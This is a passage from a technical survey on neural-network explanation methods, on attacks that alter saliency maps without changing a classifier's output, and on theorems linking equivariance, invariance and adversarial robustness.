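where the aⱼ are random Gaussian noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed it because the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical. They found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs only the network's outputs. It divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the output each time. It then fits a simple, usually linear, model that predicts the output from which patches are present, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

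*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which starts from the network's average output and reveals the input's values one at a time. Each value's attribution is the change in the expected output when that value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. For a linear model with weights wᵢ and independent inputs, the attribution of xᵢ is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where E[xᵢ] is the average value of input i.

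These methods can disagree, for example on F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from their reference values gives each input ½.

### Attacks that search for a change

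According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), the first adversarial attack on explanations came from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They look for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class.

Here I is the explanation and D measures how much it changes, for example by how much importance the top pixels lose. The attack takes 300 small steps that increase D, then keeps the image with the largest D that the model still assigns to the original class. On 512 ImageNet photographs with ε = 8, even random changes left an overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after, and the attacks were far more effective. In a picture of a truck, one attack moved the importance to a cloud above the truck.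 Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, aim for a particular explanation hᵗ. They minimise

‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation method and γ sets how strongly the attack preserves the output. After a few thousand steps, a photograph of a dog produced the explanation of a photograph of a cat. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

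They trace this vulnerability to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the level set, the surface of inputs with the same output. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. They prove that this change is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. To reduce the vulnerability, they compute the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network, which replaces max(0, z) with (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)). A smaller β reduces the curvature and tightens the bound.

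*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that an attacker who controls the model can also change its explanations arbitrarily by retraining it. The argument relies on the fact that the network's outputs on the data do not determine its derivatives in directions perpendicular to the data.

### The algebraic attack

Simpson and colleagues replace the search with a formula. For an explanation method φ, they count an input x̃ as an attack if it meets three conditions:

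1. ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so the input changes little.
2. F(x̃) = F(x), so the output stays the same.
3. φ(F, x̃) ≠ φ(F, x), so the explanation changes.

The attack is algebraic if x̃ = gx for some element g of a group. Read literally, the 2025 definition makes every attack algebraic, because it allows any group, including the group of translations, which can take x to any other input. Simpson and colleagues' 2024 paper requires the group to consist of symmetries of F, and both papers use such groups.

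The second condition is stricter than in the optimisation attacks. Ghorbani and colleagues preserve only the predicted class, and Dombrowski and colleagues preserve the output approximately. A kernel shift preserves the output exactly, and computing one requires only W. The third condition is very weak, because any difference in the explanation meets it, even one too small to see.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues used a similar idea earlier in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They added a constant shift to the input data and adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel it, which a kernel shift does not require. Many methods then gave different attributions.

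### What a kernel shift does to integrated gradients

Simpson and colleagues observe that subtracting a kernel vector u from the input has the same effect on integrated gradients as adding u to the baseline. Since a different baseline usually gives different attributions, they conclude that the explanation changes. We can also calculate the change exactly.

The gradient Wᵀ∇f(Wx + b), where f is again the rest of the network, depends on x only through Wx, so ∇F(x + u) = ∇F(x) for every u in the kernel. Now replace x by x + u and keep the baseline x′ fixed. The point at position t on the line moves by tu, which is also in the kernel, so the gradient at that point stays the same. The average gradient ḡ along the whole line therefore stays the same too, and only the factor in front of the integral changes:

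IGᵢ(x + u) − IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ + uᵢ − x′ᵢ)ḡᵢ − (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)ḡᵢ = uᵢḡᵢ.

These changes add up to u·ḡ, which is zero because every gradient is perpendicular to the kernel. Completeness also implies this, since neither F(x) nor F(x′) has changed. The attack can therefore only move importance between inputs.

Take the three-input matrix from before,

W = 1 0 1 / 0 1 1,

and let F = h₁ + 2h₂ with h = Wx. Then F = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, and the gradient is (1, 2, 3) everywhere. With baseline 0, the input x = (1, 1, 1) has attributions (1, 2, 3). Adding u = ½(1, 1, −1) gives (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), with attributions (1.5, 3, 1.5). The output is 6 both times, but the third input falls from most important to joint least important. (If the inputs are pixels that can't exceed 1, halving all the numbers gives a valid example.)

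Ghorbani and colleagues point out that nobody can attack the gradient explanation of a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere. Integrated gradients is vulnerable here because it multiplies the gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. The attack doesn't depend on curvature, and smoothing the network doesn't prevent it, because the smoothed network has the same W and so the same kernel. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input, as Smilkov and colleagues do, doesn't remove the effect either, because the change becomes uᵢ times the average of ḡᵢ over the copies.

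#### How large the change can be

Simpson and colleagues prove that the attribution changes by at most

(2‖x − x′‖₂ + ε√n)L,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of F. In the example, L = √14 and ε = 0.5, so the bound is about 16.2, whereas the largest actual change is 1.5. As ε shrinks to zero, the bound falls only to about 13.0, although the actual change disappears. The proof adds the sizes of the two attributions instead of using the fact that they nearly cancel. The exact formula gives a much better bound: the vector of all the changes has Euclidean length at most εL. In the example this is 1.87, which is also the actual length.

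The change relative to the original attribution is uᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With a black baseline, a kernel shift of at most 8/255 can therefore change a white pixel's attribution by only about 3%. A black pixel's attribution starts at zero and can gain up to 8/255 times the pixel's average gradient, so it exceeds a white pixel's attribution only if the black pixel's average gradient is far larger. The optimisation attacks can change the gradient, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

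Since the change is linear in u, an attacker who knows ḡ can find the best kernel shift for a given pixel by linear programming. The constraints are Wu = 0, the size limit and the valid pixel range.

#### When the attack fails

Corollary 5.7 in the 2025 paper states that every element of the two groups except the identity is an attack on integrated gradients. By the formula, the attack works only if some input has both uᵢ ≠ 0 and ḡᵢ ≠ 0. It fails for the many matrices that leave x unchanged and for shifts that change only pixels the network ignores. The theorem behind the corollary assumes that the attribution changes for almost all baselines and almost all directions in input space. But users choose one baseline and read the attributions pixel by pixel, and the assumption doesn't guarantee a change for that baseline or in those pixel directions.

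The 2024 paper lists four common baselines: zero, the point farthest from the input, a uniformly random point, and the input plus Gaussian noise. It states that kernel shifts work for all of them. For the Gaussian baseline, this is true only if the user keeps the baseline computed from the original image. If the user recomputes it from x + u with the same noise, the baseline also moves by u, so x − x′ and the gradients stay the same, and therefore so do the attributions.

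The same paper states that length-preserving matrices fail to change the explanation when the baseline is zero, but the three-input example disproves this. The reflection that reverses the kernel direction and fixes the row space takes (1, 1, 1) to (1/3, 1/3, 5/3). With a zero baseline, the attributions change from (1, 2, 3) to (1/3, 2/3, 5).

### SmoothGrad and C-LIME do not change

Theorem 5.11 in the 2025 paper makes the same claim for SmoothGrad: every element of the two groups except the identity is an attack. This is wrong. SmoothGrad averages ∇F(x + aⱼ), and a kernel shift leaves each of these gradients the same:

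∇F(x + u + aⱼ) = ∇F(x + aⱼ).

SmoothGrad gives the same explanation before and after the shift if it uses the same noise, and the two explanations differ only by sampling error if the noise is redrawn. The matrices in the group also move x by a kernel vector, so no element of either group can change SmoothGrad's explanation. In the example, it returns (1, 2, 3) for both inputs.

The paper's Proposition 5.10 leads to the same conclusion. For translations, it states that SmoothGrad stays the same if the network and the input both move by u. If u is a kernel vector, moving the network by u doesn't change it, so SmoothGrad also stays the same when only the input moves. The proof of Theorem 5.11 reuses the integrated gradients argument, which turns a shift of the input into a shift of the baseline, but SmoothGrad has no baseline.

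A kernel shift can change the map in two common variations of the smoothed gradient. Smilkov and colleagues set the noise level as a fraction of the difference between the largest and smallest input values, and a shift can change that difference. They also show maps multiplied by the input image, and a shift u changes each value in these maps by uᵢ times the smoothed gradient at i.

Theorem 5.13 extends the claim to LIME. It relies on a result by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, about a variant named C-LIME. This variant adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of greying out patches, and fits a linear model to the outputs without weighting the samples or penalising complexity. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in expectation,

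SG(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, F(a)),

where a is a noisy copy of x, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and cov is the covariance of each input value with the output. An attack on expected SmoothGrad would therefore also be an attack on expected C-LIME, but the symmetry groups provide none. This is also easy to see directly. A kernel shift moves all the sample points by u and leaves their outputs the same, so the fitted linear model has the same slopes and a different intercept. The slopes are the explanation.

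Simpson and colleagues also bound the change in SmoothGrad by εL√n for any affine transformation of the input. Their proof assumes the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, but only F does. For example, F(x) = |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

Averaging over enough noise does make SmoothGrad stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its expected value is Lipschitz and give the constant as M/(2σ), where M is the largest gradient and σ is the noise level. This constant is too small, because for |x|, where M = 1, the expected value has slope 0.80/σ at zero. Correcting a factor of two in the proof gives M/σ. Expected SmoothGrad is therefore stable under any small input change, and input changes in the kernel don't affect it at all.

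### SHAP, ordinary LIME and hidden neurons

Ordinary LIME and SHAP can change under a kernel shift, although Theorem 5.13 isn't the reason. In the linear example, suppose LIME treats each input as a separate patch, replaces absent inputs with 0, and has no complexity penalty. Its coefficients are then wᵢxᵢ, which change from (1, 2, 3) to (1.5, 3, 1.5). SHAP gives the same numbers if each input averages zero. For any linear model with independent inputs, the attribution of input i changes by wᵢuᵢ.

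For nonlinear networks, SHAP doesn't follow the formula for integrated gradients, because it evaluates the network on mixtures that take some values from x and the rest from other data. After the shift, a mixture contains only part of u, and that part usually isn't in the kernel, so the network's output on the mixture can change. The attributions still add up to the same total because the output for the complete input stays the same.

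Simpson and colleagues also apply their theory to neural conductance, which extends integrated gradients to hidden neurons. The conductance of neuron j is

∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dt) dt,

where hⱼ is the neuron's value along the line from the baseline to the input. A kernel shift of the input doesn't change h anywhere on this line. In the example, the conductances of the two neurons stay at 2 and 4. To change them, Simpson and colleagues apply a symmetry of the next layer to the hidden values h(x). But an attacker can change only x, and there may be no input that produces the required hidden values. If h comes after a ReLU, for example, none of its values can be negative.

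### The experiments

Simpson and colleagues trained two-layer networks on three datasets and tested integrated gradients and SHAP. They didn't test SmoothGrad or LIME, and testing those could have exposed the error in Theorem 5.11.

| Dataset | Inputs | First-layer neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 96.1% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 16 | 96.8% |
| Network traffic | 20 | 8 | 97.3% |

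For MNIST, the attack combined kernel vectors into a pattern that roughly resembles a 3, using the pixel values of a real digit as weights. Adding increasing multiples of this pattern to an image of a 5 left the network's output the same, while the explanation changed more and more. In the breast cancer data, the attack changed the measurements of a tumour that the network classified as malignant. The new explanation gave high importance to features such as mean radius and mean texture, which had little importance in the original explanation. In the network traffic data, the attack changed which features appeared important for a connection that the network attributed to an Android device.

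These examples confirm that the construction works, but they provide little evidence of how serious the threat is. On MNIST, the size limit was ε = 1, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this limit allows any valid image to be changed into any other. The largest change in the network traffic example was also 1. The paper illustrates single inputs and reports no success rates, so we can't tell how often a small kernel shift would mislead a user. It also lacks the comparison with random changes that Ghorbani and colleagues made for their attacks.

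### Is the new explanation wrong?

Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution should respond to a transformation of the input the same way the model does. Integrated gradients fails this standard because it changes even when the model's output and gradient stay the same.

However, the new attributions in the linear example are accurate. The third input has weight 3, and its value fell from 1 to 0.5, so its contribution fell from 3 to 1.5. The two larger inputs make up the difference. Ghorbani and colleagues defend saliency maps against their own attack in a similar way, arguing that the map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed input. The explanation misleads people only if they can't see that the input has changed, so the size of the shift matters.

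The right behaviour also depends on the symmetry. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) proposes measuring how consistent explanations are with a model's symmetries. For instance, if reordering a graph's nodes doesn't change the prediction, the importance scores should move with the nodes. Integrated gradients scores do move this way if the reordering leaves the baseline unchanged, even though kernel shifts change them.

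Respecting a symmetry can also make an explanation ambiguous. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the exact symmetries of a graph and shows that they force ties between nodes' importance scores. If a symmetry swaps two nodes, an equivariant method must give both the same score, so if a list of the most important nodes has room for only one of them, the choice is arbitrary.

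### Why the attack does not measure robustness

The second condition keeps the output fixed, so an algebraic attack never changes the prediction. Its success also doesn't indicate how large a perturbation would be needed to change it. The two classifiers from the previous section that share W but have different thresholds show this. Their scores differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradients and integrated gradients, and any kernel shift changes both explanations by the same amount. But changing the prediction took a perturbation twelve times as large for one as for the other.

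## Theorems on what equivariance implies for gradients and stability

The kernel symmetries in the last two sections come from trained weights, whereas an equivariant network has symmetries built into its architecture before training. Some facts about its gradients and adversarial examples follow from these architectural symmetries alone.

### Derivatives along an orbit

Suppose f is invariant to a Lie group, and A belongs to the group's Lie algebra. Then f(exp(tA)x) = f(x) for every t, and differentiating at t = 0 gives

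∇f(x) · Ax = 0.

The vector Ax is the direction in which x starts to move along its orbit. For rotations of the plane, A is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so the point (3, 1) starts to move in the direction (−1, 3). The function x₁² + x₂² is invariant to these rotations, and its gradient at (3, 1) is (6, 2), which is perpendicular to (−1, 3).

The vectors Ax span a space with at most as many dimensions as the group. Rotations of a picture form a one-dimensional group, so invariance to them removes one direction from the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. This is only approximate, because rotating a grid of pixels by a small angle requires interpolation. Shifts, rotations, scalings and shears of the plane together form a six-dimensional group, so invariance to all of them leaves at least 3,066 directions. By comparison, the first-layer kernel of the MNIST network in the previous sections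 removed 768 of 784 directions.

A finite group has no infinitesimal transformations, and its orbits are sets of separate points. At a typical image, a network that is exactly invariant to quarter turns can therefore still respond to a small change in any of the 3,072 input directions.

### Gradients and attacks move with the input

Many groups preserve Euclidean length, so each element g acts as an orthogonal matrix. Differentiating f(gx) = f(x) then gives

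∇f(gx) = g∇f(x).

Applying a symmetry g to an input x also applies g to the gradient, whose length stays the same. For example, x₁x₂ stays the same when its two inputs are swapped, and its gradient is (1, 3) at (3, 1) and (3, 1) at (1, 3). The class scores and the margins between them are the same at x and gx.

Adversarial perturbations transform in the same way, because f(gx + gδ) = f(g(x + δ)) = f(x + δ). If δ makes the network err at x, then gδ causes the same error at gx, provided that both inputs have the same correct label. The shortest adversarial perturbation therefore has the same ℓ₂ length everywhere on an orbit. An attacker who has found a perturbation for one picture only has to rotate it to attack the picture's three rotated copies, and a robustness guarantee for one picture also holds for the copies.

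For the ℓ∞ norm, this works if g only moves pixels around, as quarter turns and reflections do. It can fail for other orthogonal matrices. For example, rotating the vector (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, √2), which raises its largest entry from 1 to about 1.41.

Transformations that change lengths can also change the length of the gradient. Suppose a network's output doesn't depend on overall brightness, so that f(sx) = f(x) for every s > 0. Then its gradient at sx is ∇f(x)/s. Halving an image's brightness therefore doubles the length of the gradient and halves the distance to the decision boundary.

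If an image is itself symmetric, so that gx = x, the gradient formula becomes ∇f(x) = g∇f(x), and the gradient has the same symmetry as the image. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image is exactly its own mirror image, adding a pattern that changes sign under reflection does not change a mirror-invariant network's output to first order. These patterns span 1,536 dimensions. Larger changes along them can still alter the prediction, and few photographs are exactly symmetric.

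### Constant does not mean small

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, infer tighter robustness bounds from the constant length of the gradient along an orbit, but a constant can be large. Consider the classifier

sign(sin(K|x|²)),

where |x| is the Euclidean length of the input. It is exactly invariant to every rotation of the input space. Its decision boundaries are the spheres on which K|x|² is a multiple of π. Neighbouring boundaries differ by π/K in |x|², so near |x| = 1 they are about π/(2K) apart. With K = 1,000, every input of length 1 is within about 0.0008 of a boundary.

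This symmetry is much larger than any that designers normally build into an image classifier. With 3,072 inputs, each orbit is a 3,071-dimensional sphere, so the derivative of sin(K|x|²) is zero in every direction but one, where it reaches about 2K.

With K = 1, the classifier has the same invariances, but the boundary nearest to |x| = 1 is at |x| = √π ≈ 1.77, so changing the prediction takes a perturbation about a thousand times as large. Rotation invariance forces the boundaries to be spheres but does not determine the spacing between them.

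### Averaging over the group

To say anything about the size of the gradient, we have to know how the network came to be invariant. Suppose we start from any function f and average it over a finite group:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx),

where |G| is the number of elements and the sum runs over all of them. (An integral replaces the sum for infinite compact groups.) If f has Lipschitz constant L and the group preserves distances, each term changes by at most L‖gx − gy‖ = L‖x − y‖ between two inputs x and y. The average can't change by more than that, so f̄ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

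The group must preserve distances, or averaging a function over it can raise the function's Lipschitz constant. For example, the matrix g with rows (1, 10) and (0, −1) is its own inverse, so it forms a group together with the identity. Averaging f(x) = x₁ over this group gives x₁ + 5x₂, which raises the Lipschitz constant from 1 to √26 ≈ 5.1.

A smaller Lipschitz constant isn't enough for robustness, because a robustness guarantee divides the margin by that constant, and averaging over the group can shrink the margin too. Averaging replaces each margin with the mean margin over the orbit. For example, if the group contains x → −x, averaging the function x₁ gives zero everywhere, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero but can't distinguish any classes.

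### When averaging cannot hurt

A stronger result concerns adversarial risk, the average over the data of the highest loss that an attacker can cause within a set S of perturbations. Averaging f over the group never raises its adversarial risk under three assumptions:

1. A transformed example gx with label y is as likely as x with label y.
2. Every g maps S onto itself.
3. The loss is a convex function of the network's output.

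To prove this, take one example (x, y). Since f̄(x + δ) is the average of f(gx + gδ), convexity gives

loss(f̄(x + δ), y) ≤ average over g of loss(f(gx + gδ), y).

The attacker now chooses δ to maximize the loss. On the right-hand side, the same δ applies to every g, so allowing a separate δ for each g cannot lower the maximum. By the second assumption, gδ ranges over all of S, so each term becomes the highest loss of f around gx. After averaging over the data, each term equals the adversarial risk of f by the first assumption.

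Without an attacker, S contains only zero and the argument covers ordinary risk. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) proves that version, and *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) also recommends averaging when the loss is convex. With an attacker, if some f has the lowest possible adversarial risk, then f̄ does too, so designers can consider only invariant functions without raising the minimum adversarial risk.

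Each assumption can fail in practice. Most photographs are upright, so their distribution isn't invariant to quarter turns. The proof then bounds the risk of f̄ only by the average risk of f over all four orientations, and f may do badly on the three missing from its training data. An ℓ₂ ball satisfies the assumption on S for any orthogonal action, but an ℓ∞ ball satisfies it only if the action just moves pixels or changes their signs.

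The usual training loss is convex, but the error rate is not. Suppose the margins of the correct class on the four rotated copies of an image are 1, 1, 1 and −5. The network classifies three copies correctly. After averaging, every copy has margin −0.5, and the network gets all four wrong. Yet the average logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), falls from 1.49 to 0.97. If the scores don't vary within the attacker's range, the same numbers apply to adversarial loss and robust accuracy, so averaging can lower both.

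### Standard poses can make the output jump

Averaging over a large group takes a lot of computation. Canonicalisation gets exact invariance with less computation by moving each input to a standard member of its orbit and then running an ordinary network f on the result. For a list of numbers whose order doesn't matter, the standard member can be the sorted list.

One could rotate a cloud of points in the plane until the point farthest from the origin lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the points are (1.001, 0) and (0, 1), the first is farther out and already lies on the axis, so the cloud stays as it is. If they change to (1, 0) and (0, 1.001), the second is farther out, so the cloud makes a quarter turn clockwise, to (0, −1) and (1.001, 0). If f adds up the vertical coordinates of the rotated cloud, its output jumps from 1 to −1, even though the input moved by only 0.0014 and f has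 a Lipschitz constant of √2.

A better canonicalisation rule can't remove such jumps entirely. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) that no continuous canonicalisation exists for rotations of n points in d dimensions if n ≥ d ≥ 2. None exists for rotations and reflections together if n > d, or for reordering two or more points in two or more dimensions.

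The obstacle to a continuous choice of pose is topological. For rotations, the proof reduces to the case of two points in the plane. Pairs of points whose squared distances from the origin add up to one form a three-dimensional sphere, and their orbits form a two-dimensional sphere. A continuous choice of pose would pick one pair from each orbit, placing a copy of the two-dimensional sphere inside the three-dimensional one, where it could shrink continuously to a point. Following the orbits of these pairs as the copy shrinks would shrink the two-dimensional sphere to a point within itself, which is impossible.

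The theorem guarantees that a jump exists, but not that it lies near real data or changes the output of a given f. Dym and colleagues did find discontinuities in a trained canonicalisation pipeline for point clouds.

Averaging over a few poses instead of one doesn't necessarily help. For reorderings of n points, Dym and colleagues prove that an equally weighted average preserves continuity only if it includes all n! orders. They fix this by letting the weights depend on the input and fade to zero before a pose becomes ambiguous. In the two-point example, the poses that put either point on the axis would each get a weight of about ½ near the tie, so their outputs of roughly 1 and −1 would average to about 0 on both sides of it. For n distinct points in d dimensions, n(d − 1) weighted orders are enough, which is 100 orders for 100 points in the plane.

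Dym and colleagues tested reordering on MNIST digits converted to clouds of 100 points. A network with a discontinuous canonicalisation (sorting the points from left to right) reached 85.6% accuracy, and the best weighted average reached 88.7% using 25 sampled orders per test image. With one sampled order, the weighted averages reached only about 75%, worse than sorting. The experiment measured accuracy on unaltered data, so it doesn't show how the methods perform under attack. Continuity doesn't limit how steep a function can be, and they leave open when their construction keeps the Lipschitz constant bounded.

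### Stability to noise and to deformation

Even an invariant with a small Lipschitz constant can be sensitive to slight distortions. The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Shifting the signal changes the phases of the waves but not their amplitudes, so the amplitudes are invariant to shifts. With the usual normalisation, the transform preserves distances and discarding the phases can't increase them, so noise of length ε changes the amplitudes by at most ε.

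Compressing a pattern of 100 stripes by 1%, so that 101 stripes fit in the same width, moves the peak in the amplitudes by a whole unit of frequency. With 10 stripes, the peak would move by only a tenth of a unit. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, shows that for a signal f with frequency ξ, a stretch by a small factor s changes the amplitudes by roughly s|ξ|‖f‖. Since ξ can be arbitrarily high, no constant bounds the effect of a given stretch. This is consistent with the noise bound, because stretching a fine pattern also changes many pixel values by a large amount.

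Mallat's scattering transform avoids the problem by using wavelets, which are short localised waves. High-frequency wavelets respond to a wider band of frequencies, so a 1% stretch moves a signal by only a small fraction of the band. The transform convolves the signal with each wavelet, takes absolute values and repeats this on the results:

| | f ⋆ ψ₁ | ⋆ ψ₂ | …

Finally, it averages each output over a window. Without the absolute values, the wavelet responses would average to zero. The repetition recovers detail that the averaging would otherwise lose.

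Mallat proves two kinds of bound. For any two signals f and h,

‖S(f) − S(h)‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖,

where S is the scattering transform. The wavelet step preserves lengths, and taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart, so no layer can amplify noise. The other bound has the form given in the first section for small distortions, a constant times ‖f‖ times c(τ). For a deformation that moves each point u by τ(u), Mallat uses c(τ) = sup|∇τ| + sup|Hτ|, where ∇τ and Hτ contain the first and second derivatives of τ. The constant doesn't depend on the signal's frequency. Mallat proves stability of this kind for scattering with a finite window. That version is only approximately invariant to shifts, and the effect of a shift vanishes as the window grows.

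Other papers extend these bounds. *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (2022) proves the noise bound for signals on more general domains. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) proves deformation bounds for signals in L^q with 1 < q ≤ 2, and leaves the case q = 1 open.

If a linear classifier with margin weight vector w is applied to the scattering output, noise of length ε changes the margin by at most ‖w‖ε. This bound guarantees robustness to norm-bounded noise, but it comes from the wavelets and absolute values rather than from shift invariance.

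"Stability" can also mean robustness to changes in the network itself. In *Stability of Algebraic Neural Networks to Small Perturbations*, Parada-Mayorga and Ribeiro (2020) study networks whose filters are polynomials in a shift operator, such as the adjacency matrix of a graph. They bound the effect of an error in that operator for a fixed input, so their theorem doesn't cover adversarial perturbations of the input.

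### Max filters and transversal pooling

A max filter compares the input with a fixed template z in every position that the group allows, and returns the best match:

m(x) = max over g of z · gx.

We computed a max filter in the first section when we matched the filter 5 2 / 0 1 with an image in four orientations and took the maximum. *Group-invariant max filtering* (Cahill, Iverson and colleagues, 2022) points out that convolution followed by a maximum over the whole image is a max filter for shifts.

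Cahill and colleagues prove that a max filter's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖z‖ if the group preserves lengths. Suppose g gives the best match for x. Then m(x) = z · gx and m(y) ≥ z · gy, so m(x) − m(y) ≤ z · g(x − y) ≤ ‖z‖‖x − y‖. Exchanging x and y gives the same bound on m(y) − m(x). For the filter above, the constant is at most √30 ≈ 5.5, however large the group is. They also prove that, for shifts, certain max filters are stable to deformations in much the same way as scattering.

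Sometimes full invariance is too much. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* takes the maximum over nearby transformations only. In one design, the network compares the image with a template in 12 orientations, 30 degrees apart, and pools them in groups of three. The four outputs change places when the image makes a quarter turn, so later layers can still tell a 6 from a 9. For a rotation by an angle θ, each pooled value changes by at most

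2√π R² Λ ‖f‖ sin(|θ|/2),

where R is the radius of the template, Λ is its Lipschitz constant and f is the image. The limit for a rotation by 10 degrees is about 9% of the limit for a half turn.

This bound is the same whichever rotations the layer pools over, even if it pools over none, so it doesn't show that pooling improves stability. It also covers only rotations of the image. For pixel noise, the max filter argument shows that each pooled value changes by at most the norm of the template times the norm of the noise.

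### Keeping different inputs apart

A constant function is invariant and has Lipschitz constant zero, but it is useless for classification. A useful invariant must also keep different orbits apart. Define the orbit distance d(x, y) as the smallest value of ‖x − gy‖ over the group. An invariant map Φ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants a and b such that

a·d(x, y) ≤ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ b·d(x, y)

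for all x and y. With the best possible constants, the ratio κ = b/a is the distortion of Φ.

These constants give a robustness guarantee. Suppose any two training examples of different classes have an orbit distance of at least D, and a classifier assigns each input the class of the training example whose output under Φ is nearest. A perturbation of length ε moves the output by at most bε, and the outputs of examples from other classes are at least aD away. The prediction at a training example therefore stays correct if ε < D/(2κ). If κ = 1, this is the best radius that any invariant classifier can guarantee for all the examples, because two examples of different classes at orbit distance D have a common midpoint after a suitable transformation, and the classifier can give that midpoint only one class.

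Cahill and colleagues prove that 2n generic max filters distinguish all orbits of a finite length-preserving group acting on n inputs. A large enough set of random max filters is bi-Lipschitz with high probability. Tsoukanis (2026), in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups*, shows that distinguishing all orbits implies bi-Lipschitz bounds for any invariant Φ that is continuous, piecewise linear and satisfies Φ(sx) = sΦ(x) for all s ≥ 0. This class includes invariant ReLU networks without biases. The theorem doesn't bound κ, so by itself it gives no usable radius.

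Tsoukanis also calculates how κ behaves as the number of random max filters grows. For the group that flips the signs of n inputs, κ approaches √(1 + 2n/(π − 2)), or about 13 for n = 100. For the group that reorders n inputs, the limit grows in proportion to n^(3/2) and is at most about 810 for n = 100. Sorting the inputs is invariant to the same reorderings and has κ = 1, because the distance between two sorted lists equals the distance between their orbits. So two maps can have the same invariance and distinguish the same orbits but give very different guarantees.

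*Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (2023) proves that a bi-Lipschitz invariant is not differentiable at any input that some non-identity group element leaves unchanged. For the group that flips the sign of a single number, both x² and |x| distinguish all orbits. The function x² is smooth but nearly flat around zero, so it compresses distances there without limit, whereas |x| preserves orbit distances exactly but has a kink at zero.

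The guarantee D/(2κ) depends on the distance between orbits, which can be much smaller than the distance between the images. The 2×2 images 1 0 / 0 0 and 0 0 / 0 0.9 are about 1.35 apart, but rotating one by a half turn brings it within 0.1 of the other. If they belong to different classes, no classifier that is invariant to quarter turns can withstand all perturbations of length 0.05 at both images. An unconstrained classifier can withstand all perturbations shorter than 0.67. Invariance to shifts can reduce the margin in the same way.

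## Theorems on when invariance costs robustness

A shift-invariant classifier treats all shifted copies of an image alike, which can reduce the distance between classes. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this effect with two images, one from each class. Each has d pixels, all grey (0) except for one, which is white (+1) in the first class and black (−1) in the second, at the same position. Shifts are circular, so pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite edge.

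### One bright dot and one dark dot

An unrestricted linear classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. The scores are then +1 and −1, and each image lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary. No classifier can do better for both images, because they are only 2 apart.

A shift-invariant linear classifier must give every pixel the same weight. If the weight vector has length 1, each weight is 1/√d and the scores are ±1/√d, so the distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 1/√d. For an image the size of an MNIST digit, with d = 784, that is 1/28, or about 0.036. An attacker only has to subtract slightly more than 1/784 from every pixel. The white dot stays almost as bright as before, but the pixel sum becomes negative and the prediction changes. (Singla and colleagues give margins twice as large, because they measure the whole gap between the classes.)

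Their general theorem uses the DC component of an image,

f_dc(x) = (1/√d) Σ xᵢ,

which is its average brightness times √d. A linear classifier can separate two sets of images, together with all their shifts, only if the DC components of the two sets don't overlap. The largest possible distance to the boundary is half the gap between them. To prove this, take any weight vector w of length 1. The average of w·x over all shifts of x is f_dc(w) f_dc(x), and the worst shift can't score better than the average. Since f_dc(w) is at most 1, and equals 1 only when all the weights are the same, equal weights are the best choice.

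### Wide networks that learn the linear answer

Singla and colleagues extend the example to networks with infinitely many hidden neurons. Training such a network amounts to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. They train on just two images, x with label +1 and −x with label −1. For a fully connected network with two layers, ReLU activations and no biases, the kernel is

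k(z, x) = (1/π) [2(z·x)(π − φ) + ‖z‖‖x‖ sin φ],

where φ is the angle between z and x. Replacing x by −x changes φ to π − φ, so the sine terms cancel in the difference:

k(z, x) − k(z, −x) = 2 z·x.

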